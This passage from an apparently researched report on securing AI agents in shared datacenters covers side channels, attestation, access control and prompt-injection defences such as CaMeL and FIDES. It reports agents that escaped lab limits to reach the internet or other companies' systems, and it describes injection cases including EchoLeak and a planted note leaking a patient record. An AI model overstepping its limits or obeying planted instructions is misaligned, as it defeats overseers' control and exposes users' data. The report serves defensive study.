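| Profiles that revealed all the credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Similarity is 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and L is the length of the longer text. One wrong letter in "repeat the kidney test", which has 22 characters, gives 1 − 1/22, or 95.5%. The operator could therefore still learn what the clinic had asked from most of the imperfect results. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 ms with Llama and 346 ms with Gemma, too short a delay for a doctor waiting for a letter to notice.

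An attacker in a neighbouring GPU partition could estimate little more than the length of a prompt. The hypervisor can learn much more because it can pause its victim at every step, which removes most of the noise. The tests used an easy target, a small model on a virtual machine with one processor core that handled one prompt at a time. A larger model would be no safer, since the attack needs only the model's vocabulary, which is usually public. A busy server that tokenizes many customers' prompts at once would probably be harder to follow.

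### Hiding which words the tokenizer reads

The proposed defence is a data-oblivious tokenizer, which reads memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the text. The simplest version would read the whole table for every lookup and keep only the entry it needed. That completely hides which entry was used but is very slow.

*OTRO* (2026) uses a faster method called square-root ORAM (oblivious RAM). In its classic form, the program stores n entries and some dummies in a table in secret random order, and keeps a separate holding area for about √n entries. Each lookup scans the whole holding area and then reads one place in the table. If the requested entry is already in the holding area, the program reads a dummy instead, so it never reads the same place twice between shuffles. It reshuffles everything after about √n lookups. For Llama 3.2's vocabulary, √n is about 358, so a lookup touches a few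 hundred entries instead of 128,256, plus its share of the reshuffling.

Hornetz and colleagues tested a different oblivious table. It was 53 to 369 times slower than an ordinary one, but still took only microseconds per token. At 5 microseconds per token, a context of 10,000 tokens would take 50 ms, which is short compared with the model's own processing time. A context of 68,000 tokens would take about a third of a second, and an agent that resends its whole context would have this delay at every step. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that long prompts may need a more efficient method.

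The oblivious table needs entries of a fixed size, so it can't hold tokens longer than that size. A 32-byte limit excluded 3,976 tokens from the vocabulary, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. An 8-byte limit would have missed 10%.

An oblivious tokenizer protects only the tokenizer's own memory accesses. When A searches for a patient's earlier letters, the memory it reads also depends on the patient, and a hypervisor could watch that too. Intel could protect against this more generally by letting customers forbid page blocking, or by changing the cache so that the host's reads no longer reveal what a protected machine has used. Until then, software inside the machine can watch for an unusual number of interruptions and might at least alert the clinic.

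### A genuine report from the wrong machine

TEE.fail and DDRop let an attacker forge attestation. An attacker can do just as much harm with a genuine attestation report by diverting the connection, so that the data goes to a different machine from the one the report describes. In July 2026, the Dresden group found that none of seven ways of tying a report to a connection prevented this. The flaw also affected Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems. SC Media says the flaw was rated high severity and the internet standards group working on these connections is adopting formal verification.

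*TEE Anchor* gives a more optimistic account of well-designed systems. A weak design puts only a random number from the connection into the report, so an attacker in the middle can pass that number to the real machine and get back a report that contains it. A stronger design includes the server's certificate, so the attacker also needs the matching private key or the attestation key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) likewise traces earlier attacks on some designs to compromised credentials that a server reuses across many connections. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about whether to assume that the attacker has stolen a key. That assumption is reasonable after TEE.fail, which extracted both attestation and signing keys.

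The same paper proposes TLSLatch, which ties attestation to information that exists only for the current connection. Operators can add it without changing their applications or certificates, which makes them more likely to use it.

The connection to the clinic's key service is less exposed to this than most, because only A's machine can decrypt the data key the service sends. A's connection to the model server is a bigger concern, because A sends the whole patient record over it.

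### Are these attacks out of scope?

AMD announced no fix for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and Arm responded to Battering RAM the same way.

Chip makers have a fair case for excluding physical attacks from their promises. They publish these limits in advance, they can't guard their customers' buildings, and full protection would leave every customer with less memory and slower machines. They have also repaired flaws that fall within their promises, as AMD did with Mior. But many customers rent confidential machines because they don't want to trust the operator, and the operator always has physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might get it, including contractors,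 anyone who handles the server during shipping, and authorities with a legal order. The exclusion was easier to defend when an interposer cost $170,000 than it is at $159. Sellers should tell customers like the clinic that they are protected from the operator's software and remote staff, but not from people with physical access to the server.

Excluding side channels is harder to accept. AMD describes the techniques in *TDXRay* as already known, documented and out of scope, and advises developers to write constant-time code. Intel also excludes side channels of this type. Specialists who maintain a small encryption library can follow that advice, but a clinic that sends its prompts to someone else's model server can't rewrite the tokenizer. TDXRay is also close to the threat that confidential virtual machines exist to stop, because it works without physical access to the machine. It requires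 only control of the hypervisor, which an intruder might get with an administrator's stolen password.

The chip makers don't consistently leave side channels to their customers either. Intel, for example, has added defences to TDX that make it harder for the host to run a virtual machine one instruction at a time. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned Intel and six companies with an interest in private AI services, including Apple, Google and OpenAI. The six companies can fix their own tokenizers without waiting for new chips.

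### What B could do

With an ordinary account, B can't carry out any of the main attacks described here. B's owner can't install an interposer, and Mior, Skyfall and TDXRay all require control of the hypervisor, which B doesn't have. To divert A's connection, B would need access to the network between A and the model server that a tenant doesn't normally have.

B could first try to take over the host, for instance with Januscape or the KVM flaw that The Hacker News reported in November. B could then attempt Skyfall or TDXRay, depending on the processor. A's confidential machine still helps, because B needs two serious flaws on the same host instead of one.

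B could have exploited one weakness directly. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in some versions of Intel's trusted module that let a malicious confidential machine leak the module's memory one bit at a time. B's owner would only have had to rent a TDX machine on the affected host. The flaw exposed the module's memory rather than A's and did not let an attacker change anything, but the module manages the page tables for every confidential machine on the host. Intel has published an advisory on the flaw.

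B's owner might have more success extracting an attestation key from a server of their own, outside the datacenter. The equipment costs under $1,000, not counting the server, and none of A's memory protections can prevent the extraction. The clinic's defence is to have its key service accept reports only from the operator's machines.

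## Access control: what each agent may read, write and call

Agent A often requests things from other programs, such as records from the clinic's database, dates from the booking agent or a PDF of the finished letter. Agent B does the same for its own owner. Each program has to decide which requests to grant. A wrong decision can give B a patient's record even if every page table and encryption key works as intended.

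### The access matrix

Lampson, who posed the confinement problem, proposed in 1971 that such rules could form a table, now called an access matrix. It has a row for each program that makes requests and a column for each thing a program might use. Suppose the operator offers its customers a tool that converts documents to PDF, and lets the tool read everything so that it can serve all of them.

| | Patient database | Code repository | File tool |
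|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Read | | Call |
| Agent B | | Read, write | Call |
| File tool | Read | Read | |

An access matrix with a row for each of 500 agents and a column for each of 10,000 resources would have 5 million cells, almost all of them empty, so systems store only the filled ones. Most store them by column, which gives each resource an access list. The patient database has the list "agent A: read; file tool: read" and checks the name of whoever makes a request against it. Storing the matrix by row instead gives each program a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. Agent A has one capability for reading the patient database and another for calling the file tool.

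Access lists and capabilities can describe the same matrix. With an access list, the clinic can easily see who can read its records and remove a name. Capabilities make it easy to see everything B could damage, and they let a program pass on a single right without anyone editing a list. The two methods behave very differently when one program acts for another.

### The confused deputy

Agent B is not allowed to access the record of patient 4071, but it asks the file tool to convert that record to PDF. The tool requests the record from the patient database, which finds the tool on its access list and returns the record. The tool then sends B the PDF.

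Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a file of customers' bills. A customer told the compiler to write its output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The check fails because the tool uses its own rights to carry out somebody else's request. If R(x) is the set of rights in row x, an agent that may call the tool effectively has

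R(agent) ∪ R(tool).

For B, this includes reading the patient database. A stricter check on the tool's identity, even with attestation, wouldn't help because the request does come from the file tool.

The tool could instead identify the caller and look up its rights itself. This works if the tool's developers include the check everywhere, including in previews and overnight batch jobs, and keep their copy of the rules up to date. The developers of every other shared tool would have to do the same.

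With capabilities, the operator can remove the tool's standing permission to read files. Whoever wants a file converted has to send a capability for it with the request. A has a capability for the patient's record and sends it. B can send the record's name, but the name grants no access and the tool has no rights of its own for B to use, so B's effective rights shrink back to R(B). A bug in the tool could still misuse what A sends.

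On a single machine, a kernel such as seL4 can keep capabilities in memory that programs can't write to. Between machines, the issuer has to sign them. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a definition for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools:

c = (t, params, scope, ttl, σ)

Here t is the tool, params are the arguments it may receive, scope is read, write or execute, ttl is the capability's lifetime and σ is the issuer's signature. For A's letter, the capability might let the file tool read patient 4071's record for five minutes. Before each call, a separate layer of software checks that the agent holds a valid, unexpired capability for the tool and that the capability covers the arguments and the operation.

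The framework also restricts the order in which an agent may use tools, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The clinic might let A read records and search the web, but not search the web after reading a record.

### Giving less, and taking it back

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, a program should have only the rights its job requires. Agent A works on one letter at a time, but its database credential opens every record it may ever need. If the clinic has 20,000 patients, limiting the credential to the current patient's record would let a thief who stole it read one record instead of 20,000.

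Agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The paper attributes this to agents planning without information about how much privilege each tool carries. An agent's credential therefore has to limit what the agent can do.

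Rights should also shrink whenever one agent delegates to another. To confirm an appointment, the booking agent may need patient 4071's phone number but nothing else in the record. Birgisson and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, showed how A could narrow a token without asking the database for a new one. The database issues the token with a code that it computes from its secret key K, and A extends the code for each restriction it adds:

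σ₀ = HMAC(K, token's identifier)

σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

A adds "patient 4071's phone number only" and "until 14:10", then sends the booking agent the identifier, both restrictions and σ₂. The database holds K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the result matches σ₂. The booking agent can add further restrictions, but removing one would require inverting HMAC, which is infeasible.

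Expiry limits the damage from a stolen token. A 90-day key stolen at a random moment stays useful to the thief for 45 days on average, and a ten-minute token for five minutes. Short lifetimes suit agents, which may sit idle for hours between steps and can get a new token when they resume. But the service that issues tokens must then be available at all times, because an agent soon stops working without it.

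Revoking a right early is easy with an access list, since the clinic can delete the entry. It is harder with a capability, because copies may be anywhere. Either the database has to check every request against a list of cancelled capabilities, or the clinic has to route each use through an intermediary that it can disconnect. If a token expires in ten minutes, waiting may be good enough. Revocation can't remove a record that is already in an agent's context window.

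### Proving who is asking, and for whom

Before agent A can get a token, it has to prove that it is A. A password in a configuration file would be one more long-lived secret to steal. Workload identity systems such as SPIFFE avoid this by checking facts about the running program, such as which machine it is on and which account started it, then issuing a short-lived certificate that renews automatically. But if the operator's software supplies those facts, the operator can impersonate A. A clinic worried about that should also require an attestation report.

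The database also needs to identify the person A is acting for. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, handles this kind of delegation. The doctor logs in to the clinic's login service and approves A's access, and the service gives A a token. A good token for one letter would contain the following.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Acting for | The doctor |
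| Acting program | Agent A |
| Accepted by | The patient database only |
| Permission | Read patient 4071's record |
| Expires | In ten minutes |

If the token didn't name A, the clinic's log would show that the doctor had read the record personally. If it didn't name the database, the booking agent could take a token that A had sent it and use it to read records. The rights that A ends up with should be

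R(doctor) ∩ R(A) ∩ R(task),

so A can't read the record of a patient whom the doctor isn't allowed to see.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says people commonly give an agent their own password instead. It warns that this leaves nobody clearly accountable, which is particularly serious for health information. NIST also criticises long-lived keys that work for anyone who has a copy. One remedy it suggests is DPoP, which ties a token to a private key. The agent has to sign each request with that key, so an intruder who copies only the token can't use it. Ordinary OAuth permissions are often broad, such as "read patient records", but the Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a token specify a single record.

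Asking the doctor to approve every step is a weak substitute for narrow tokens, because a doctor who has to click "allow" thirty times a day will soon stop reading the requests. NIST compares these repeated approvals to attacks in which intruders send so many login prompts that the victim eventually approves one.

### What MCP and A2A require

MCP bases its authorisation rules on OAuth. The November 2025 revision requires a server that agents reach over the web to reject tokens issued for any other service, and forbids it from forwarding an agent's token to another service. Both rules are meant to prevent the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its access. But authorisation in MCP is optional, and a server that runs as a local program on the agent's machine gets its credentials from its environment instead.

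*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that MCP has no equivalent of Android's central permission system, so each server's developers are left to write their own checks. Some servers have none. Many check once and store the result without recording which agent it was for. Suppose the shared file tool works this way and the doctor approves A's access in the morning. When B calls the tool in the afternoon, the stored approval still applies, and B gets A's files. Fewer servers require new authorisation when a different agent calls.

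A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for agents that delegate work to each other, leaves even more to the developers. Each agent publishes a card that lists the login methods it accepts, and it must authenticate incoming requests. The agent's owner decides what an authenticated caller may do. The booking agent could verify that A is calling and still have no rule about whether A may move someone's appointment.

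### Standards in late 2026

NIST has not yet published a standard for agent identity. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards could work for agents, in a draft concept titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The candidate standards include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, the listing for a talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the demonstration as planned.

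Supporting work has moved faster. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens. They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens securely (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agents.

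The Hogan Lovells summary adds that the project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. This makes sense for a first demonstration, since a company controls its own agents and can give them all identities. But the clinic's booking agent belongs to another firm, and shared rules would help most with agents like it.

NIST holds that agents mostly raise old identity problems again, and that existing standards are the right foundation for solving them. Several readers who commented on the August post disagreed in part. One pointed out that a system grants authority at one moment, but an agent may later switch tools, delegate or find another route to its goal. Each identity and permission along the way can be valid even though nobody authorised the result. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, may narrow this gap by carrying the original authorisation through the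 whole chain of calls, so that each service can check what the doctor first approved.

### AgentBound

MCP servers that run locally usually inherit all the rights of the agent that starts them. If A's letter templates come from such a server, the server's code can read anything in A's virtual machine that A can. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) confines these servers without changing their code.

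Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, like the permissions of an Android app. These include reading files, connecting to the network and reading environment variables (settings that often contain passwords). AgentBound calls them capabilities, but they are declarations rather than references that one program can pass to another. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows each entry to specifics, such as a single folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container that contains only those folders and blocks all other addresses. The template server would get a folder of templates, a folder for finished letters and no network access.

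Few developers have written manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' maintainers, but only a quarter replied. The maintainers accepted 17 manifests and rejected 4, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%. Another 4 were still under discussion. With only 21 verdicts, the true figure could plausibly be between 60% and 92%, even if the maintainers who replied were typical.

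The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 96.5% of the individual entries matched those in the models' manifests. That figure is inflated because most servers need only a few of the 17 possible permissions, and each one correctly left out counts as a match. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most mistakes were omissions, which stop a server from working properly but don't expose anything. Six mistakes were dangerous because they granted unnecessary permissions.

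In tests on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped the attacks on eight, stopped some of those on a ninth and missed the other five. It blocked a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address, because that address wasn't on the list of allowed addresses. It did not block a time server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the agent was allowed to make payments. It also missed an attack that used only the server's permitted access to its database.

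AgentBound added an average of 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds to an operation and roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up. Either delay would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each model reply.

I worry more about two details of the design. AgentBound installs the server's package before turning on network restrictions, so malicious code that runs during installation might be able to send data out first. It also relies on the user to approve specific folders and addresses, sometimes on every run, which encourages the careless clicking that NIST warns about. In the security tests, one tester gave all the approvals. Because a Docker container shares its kernel with the rest of the machine, AgentBound doesn't replace A's virtual machine but adds a second barrier inside it.

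Later systems try to catch some of what AgentBound misses by checking each call instead of each server. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Open Agent Passport, which checks every tool call against a fixed policy before it runs. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much legitimate work the policy still allowed, because refusing every call would also produce 0%. The survey also covers SEAgent, which tracks how information flows between agents and tools and treats one agent's abuse of another's rights as a form of the confused deputy problem. *SMCP* (2026) proposes building similar checks into the protocol, with a policy engine that evaluates each call in its full context, including who started the task. These designs look stronger than AgentBound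 on paper, but they depend on someone writing a policy that can distinguish a good payment from a bad one.

### Shared memory stores

A and B may both keep their long-term notes in a vector database that the operator runs for all its customers. Like a semantic cache, the database returns the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

The cheapest arrangement is a single index for all tenants, where each note has a label naming its tenant and the database filters every search by that label. If the database filters only after it has found the closest matches, A may get nothing back. With 1,000 tenants who store similar notes in similar amounts, the ten closest matches would include on average 0.01 of A's notes. Filtering during the search avoids this. In both cases, the database has to take the tenant's name from the searching agent's verified token. If it takes the name from the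 query that the agent writes, B can get the clinic's notes by naming the clinic.

A single query without the filter can return anyone's notes. The mistake may be hard to spot, because the search returns notes that resemble the question. A doctor who asks about a kidney patient could get plausible notes about another clinic's kidney patient.

In May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server that let customers' AI tools search their work data. About a month later the company found a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another, and took the server offline. Asana said that about 1,000 customers were affected and that the cause was a software fault, not an attack. Each user had logged in properly, but the server evidently failed to limit them to their own organisation's data.

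A separate index for each tenant is safer, because a search that omits the filter still covers only one tenant's notes. But the operator has to manage many small indexes, and searching the wrong one would still leak another tenant's notes. At the 7.4 MB that Chang and colleagues measured for a typical research session, 10,000 indexes would take only 74 GB of storage.

Encrypting each tenant's notes under a different key adds protection against both kinds of mistake, since B would receive text that it can't decrypt. But the database needs readable embeddings to compare them, and embeddings can reveal much of the original text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings, and recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. The clinic would therefore have to encrypt the embeddings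 too, and the shared database could then no longer search them.

For a store as small as A's, the best option is probably to keep the whole index as one encrypted file outside the shared database. A can load the file into its own confidential virtual machine and search it there. A large shared archive would need separate indexes instead.

Write permissions need as much care as read permissions. If the booking agent can add notes to A's store, anyone who takes over the booking agent can influence A's later letters. The booking agent could instead write to a separate section for appointment notes, which A reads but does not treat as medical facts.

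### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

The clinic could instruct A to open only the current patient's record. A would usually comply, but other text in the context window can override the instruction, and the model can misread it. A check in A's control program is more reliable, but a malicious library in the same process can bypass or change it.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that the model and its control program should only propose actions, while the environment around them decides which actions to allow. Some control programs let plugins replace their core parts, so these programs are a particularly bad place for a security guarantee. NVIDIA points to several incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that had gone beyond their intended limits. Some found an unexpected route from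 a laboratory environment to the internet, and some got into other companies' systems. These agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do this. They show that a capable agent may look for gaps in its restrictions without any intruder telling it to.

NVIDIA has an interest in the conclusion because it develops open-source software of this kind, called OpenShell. But Forough and colleagues cite independent evidence that supports the same conclusion, a test in which over 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded against agents without a sandbox.

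A could send its database requests through a separate program called a broker. The broker checks each request against the policy, adds the credential and forwards it. A never sees the credential, so malicious code inside A can misuse the connection while it runs but can't steal the credential and use it elsewhere. The broker only works if A has no other route to the database or the internet. If A starts helper agents, they need brokers too, with limits no wider than A's. NVIDIA also recommends that warning signs, such as unusual activity, should only ever reduce an agent's rights. Otherwise an intruder could gain access by making A's behaviour look safe.

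The broker's location also matters, because if it runs in the operator's ordinary host software, a dishonest administrator can change the policy or copy the credential. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that NVIDIA now offers optional hardware monitoring alongside OpenShell. The clinic could also put the broker in a confidential virtual machine, much as Omega does with its policy engine, or run it in the clinic's own building next to the database. Running it in the clinic is the simplest option to trust, and it shouldn't add much delay because every record already comes from there.

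## Harmful text that arrives through permitted channels

Agent A has to read text that other people wrote, even if its memory, keys and permissions are well protected. Its language model receives the whole context window as one sequence of tokens, with the clinic's instructions next to whatever the tools return. An ordinary cloud service follows code that its developers fixed in advance, but Forough and colleagues point out that data can steer what an agent does next.

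Processors once had a similar weakness. They keep code and data in the same memory, so attackers could send a program data that the processor would run as code. Operating systems now mark areas of memory that the processor must not execute. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models have no dependable equivalent, because they can't reliably tell instructions from data.

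### A note from B

Suppose the operator runs a shared store where customers' agents save tips about the datacenter's tools. Agents A and B may both read and add to it. B's owner adds a note that looks like advice on converting letters to PDF, but also includes an instruction for the reader to save the original record in the store.

The doctor asks for the kidney letter. A fetches the record, has trouble with the PDF and searches the store for help. B's note is the closest match, so it enters A's context next to the record. If the model treats the note as a legitimate instruction, A copies the record into the store and B reads it there.

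Every permission check passed, and B never touched A's memory or keys. But the clinic opened the store for tips about tools, not for patient records or instructions to A, so A has lost its informational boundary. A is now a confused deputy, as the file tool was in the earlier example.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs reported a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), to Microsoft. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats to answer questions. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an attacker only had to send the employee an email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot something that made it retrieve the email, the attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chats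 and internal documents.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how several defences failed together. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions missed the email because it read like a normal request to its human recipient. The filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers was incomplete. Microsoft also let the employee's software load content only from approved sites, but one of those sites passed requests on to other sites.

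Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. Willison (2025) disagrees in a post titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, describing it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. What seems new is that the victim didn't have to click anything.

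Willison warns against any system that combines private data, text that may come from attackers, and a way to send data out. In the example, A has all three. The simplest defence is to remove one of them, for instance by letting A read the shared store but not write to it. A would then need another way to send the record out, such as a message to the booking agent.

### How often planted text works

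In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured attacks that pass from one agent to another. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software. In their version, a coordinating agent delegates work to two to four specialists, such as one for email and one for the calendar. The researchers planted instructions in the data that the tools returned, and ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each of five models.

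Without special defences, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. The rate was 36.1% against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. Flash Lite's rate was probably low only because it is a weak agent, since it completed just 28% of the tasks when nobody attacked it.

GPT-5.5's result is encouraging but doesn't show that the model is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model tested. Zero successes in 949 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^1000).

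Planting false information in an agent's memory seems to work more reliably than planting commands. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) reports that agents built with four common frameworks repeated a false claim planted in their session memory in 67% to 93% of responses. OpenClaw had the lowest rate, but it also gave the fewest correct answers when nothing had been planted. Repeating a claim is a much smaller failure than sending out a patient's record, so the clinic can't use these rates to estimate how likely B's note is to work.

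Removing B's permission to write to a store may not be enough, because agents write notes based on what people ask them. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), attackers planted harmful records in an agent's memory just by sending it queries. They succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the records then produced the result the attackers wanted in about 60% to over 90% of cases. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a poisoned note in one agent's private memory can move into shared memory and influence an agent that never encountered the attacker.

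### A separate context for each tool call

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The model is like a user an attacker might trick, and the software that runs it is like a kernel, which must enforce its rules whatever the user does. They tested four popular open-source agents against 16 attacks, mostly with the recommended settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

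| Agent | Design | Successful attacks | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Built for security | 7 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very little code | 7 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside NVIDIA's sandbox | 11 | 0 |

All four agents let one user extract data from another user's session and could be made to message outsiders. NemoClaw's result is the most relevant here because its sandbox protected the host's files and stored credentials but did not separate users inside the agent. The researchers mainly used one open-weight model. When they repeated the tests on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, the data theft didn't succeed within their budget, so a better model helps somewhat. They studied agents that people run themselves, and a hosted service may separate its users better.

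None of the four agents isolated one task from another. When ordinary programs run in a chain, each receives only the previous one's output. These agents instead put the output of successive tools into a single context, where it can influence every later step.

Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a scoped context that contains only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output. A would then read B's note in a context that held the PDF question but no patient record. It would send the letter from another context, which held the letter and the patient's address but not the note. They also suggest separate storage for each user.

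Pirch and colleagues have not built this. It is difficult because the contexts have to exchange results, and a summary of B's note may repeat B's instruction. The software therefore has to keep a record that the summary came from B, and the researchers suggest attaching labels to do this.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, labels data by source and secrecy and carries the labels through every step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. In one version of their scheme, each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted and has a set of permitted readers. If the agent derives z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

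readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so by default the output gets the combined label of the whole context.

| Data | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's request | Trusted | Clinic, patient |
| Patient's record | Trusted | Clinic, patient |
| B's note | Untrusted | Everyone |
| A's context with all three | Untrusted | Clinic, patient |

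Before each tool call, software outside the model can apply two rules:

1. The agent may take a consequential action only if it made the decision in a trusted context.
2. The agent may send data out only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

Suppose A now tries to copy the record into the shared store. All tenants can read the store, but only the clinic and the patient may read the record, so rule 2 blocks the copy, even if nothing recognises B's note as an attack. Rule 1 prevents the note from making A send the patient a frightening letter, which rule 2 alone would allow because the patient is a permitted reader.

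Rule 1 also blocks the letter that the doctor asked for, because once A has read an untrusted note, its whole context is untrusted and it can't take any more consequential actions. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid some of this unwanted blocking by keeping untrusted text away from the model that selects the agent's actions.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. For the letter, the program might fetch the record, look up a tip, have the second model write the text, convert it and send it to the patient. An interpreter runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, then checks these labels before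 every tool call. B's note might spoil the letter's wording, but it can't make A copy the record into the store, because the program has no such step.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model decide as it works whether to read data that would worsen its context's label. When a tool returns such data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask a separate model about it, or open it, which worsens the label.

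FIDES can also limit the separate model's answer to yes or no, or to one choice from a short list. If A asks which of four page sizes the note recommends, B can influence A's plan by at most 2 bits, and the clinic might accept that risk. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

They ran AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage completed when nobody was attacking.

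| Protection | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

By the paper's count, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. But the average task completion rate fell from 84% to 50%. The rules alone had lowered it by 42 points, and hiding data in variables recovered only 8 of them. Hiding data lowered the completion rate for travel tasks, because the rules already allowed most of the actions those tasks needed and GPT-4o often misused the variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model.

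Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carried out together. It lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner has to write its program before it sees any data, and the need for an extra step sometimes becomes clear only later.

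Other assessments of CaMeL differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The SecureClaw team had an interest in the result and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. Performance also depends heavily on setup, because CaMeL's planner needs a description of each tool's output format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit.

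### Fewer approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to labels. The tests count a blocked action as a failure but let the unprotected agent act without restriction. In practice, many agents ask a person before every consequential action. The software can use labels to identify actions that are safe to take without asking, so the person has fewer requests to approve.

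That seems right for the clinic, which would be unlikely to let an unprotected A send letters unsupervised. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and rules, so it can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human approval, and reduced the total number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

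Microsoft now offers FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, but each developer still has to supply correct labels and rules. If the operator marked the shared store as trusted because it runs the store, FIDES would accept B's note both as data and as a reason to act.

### Labels lost between agents

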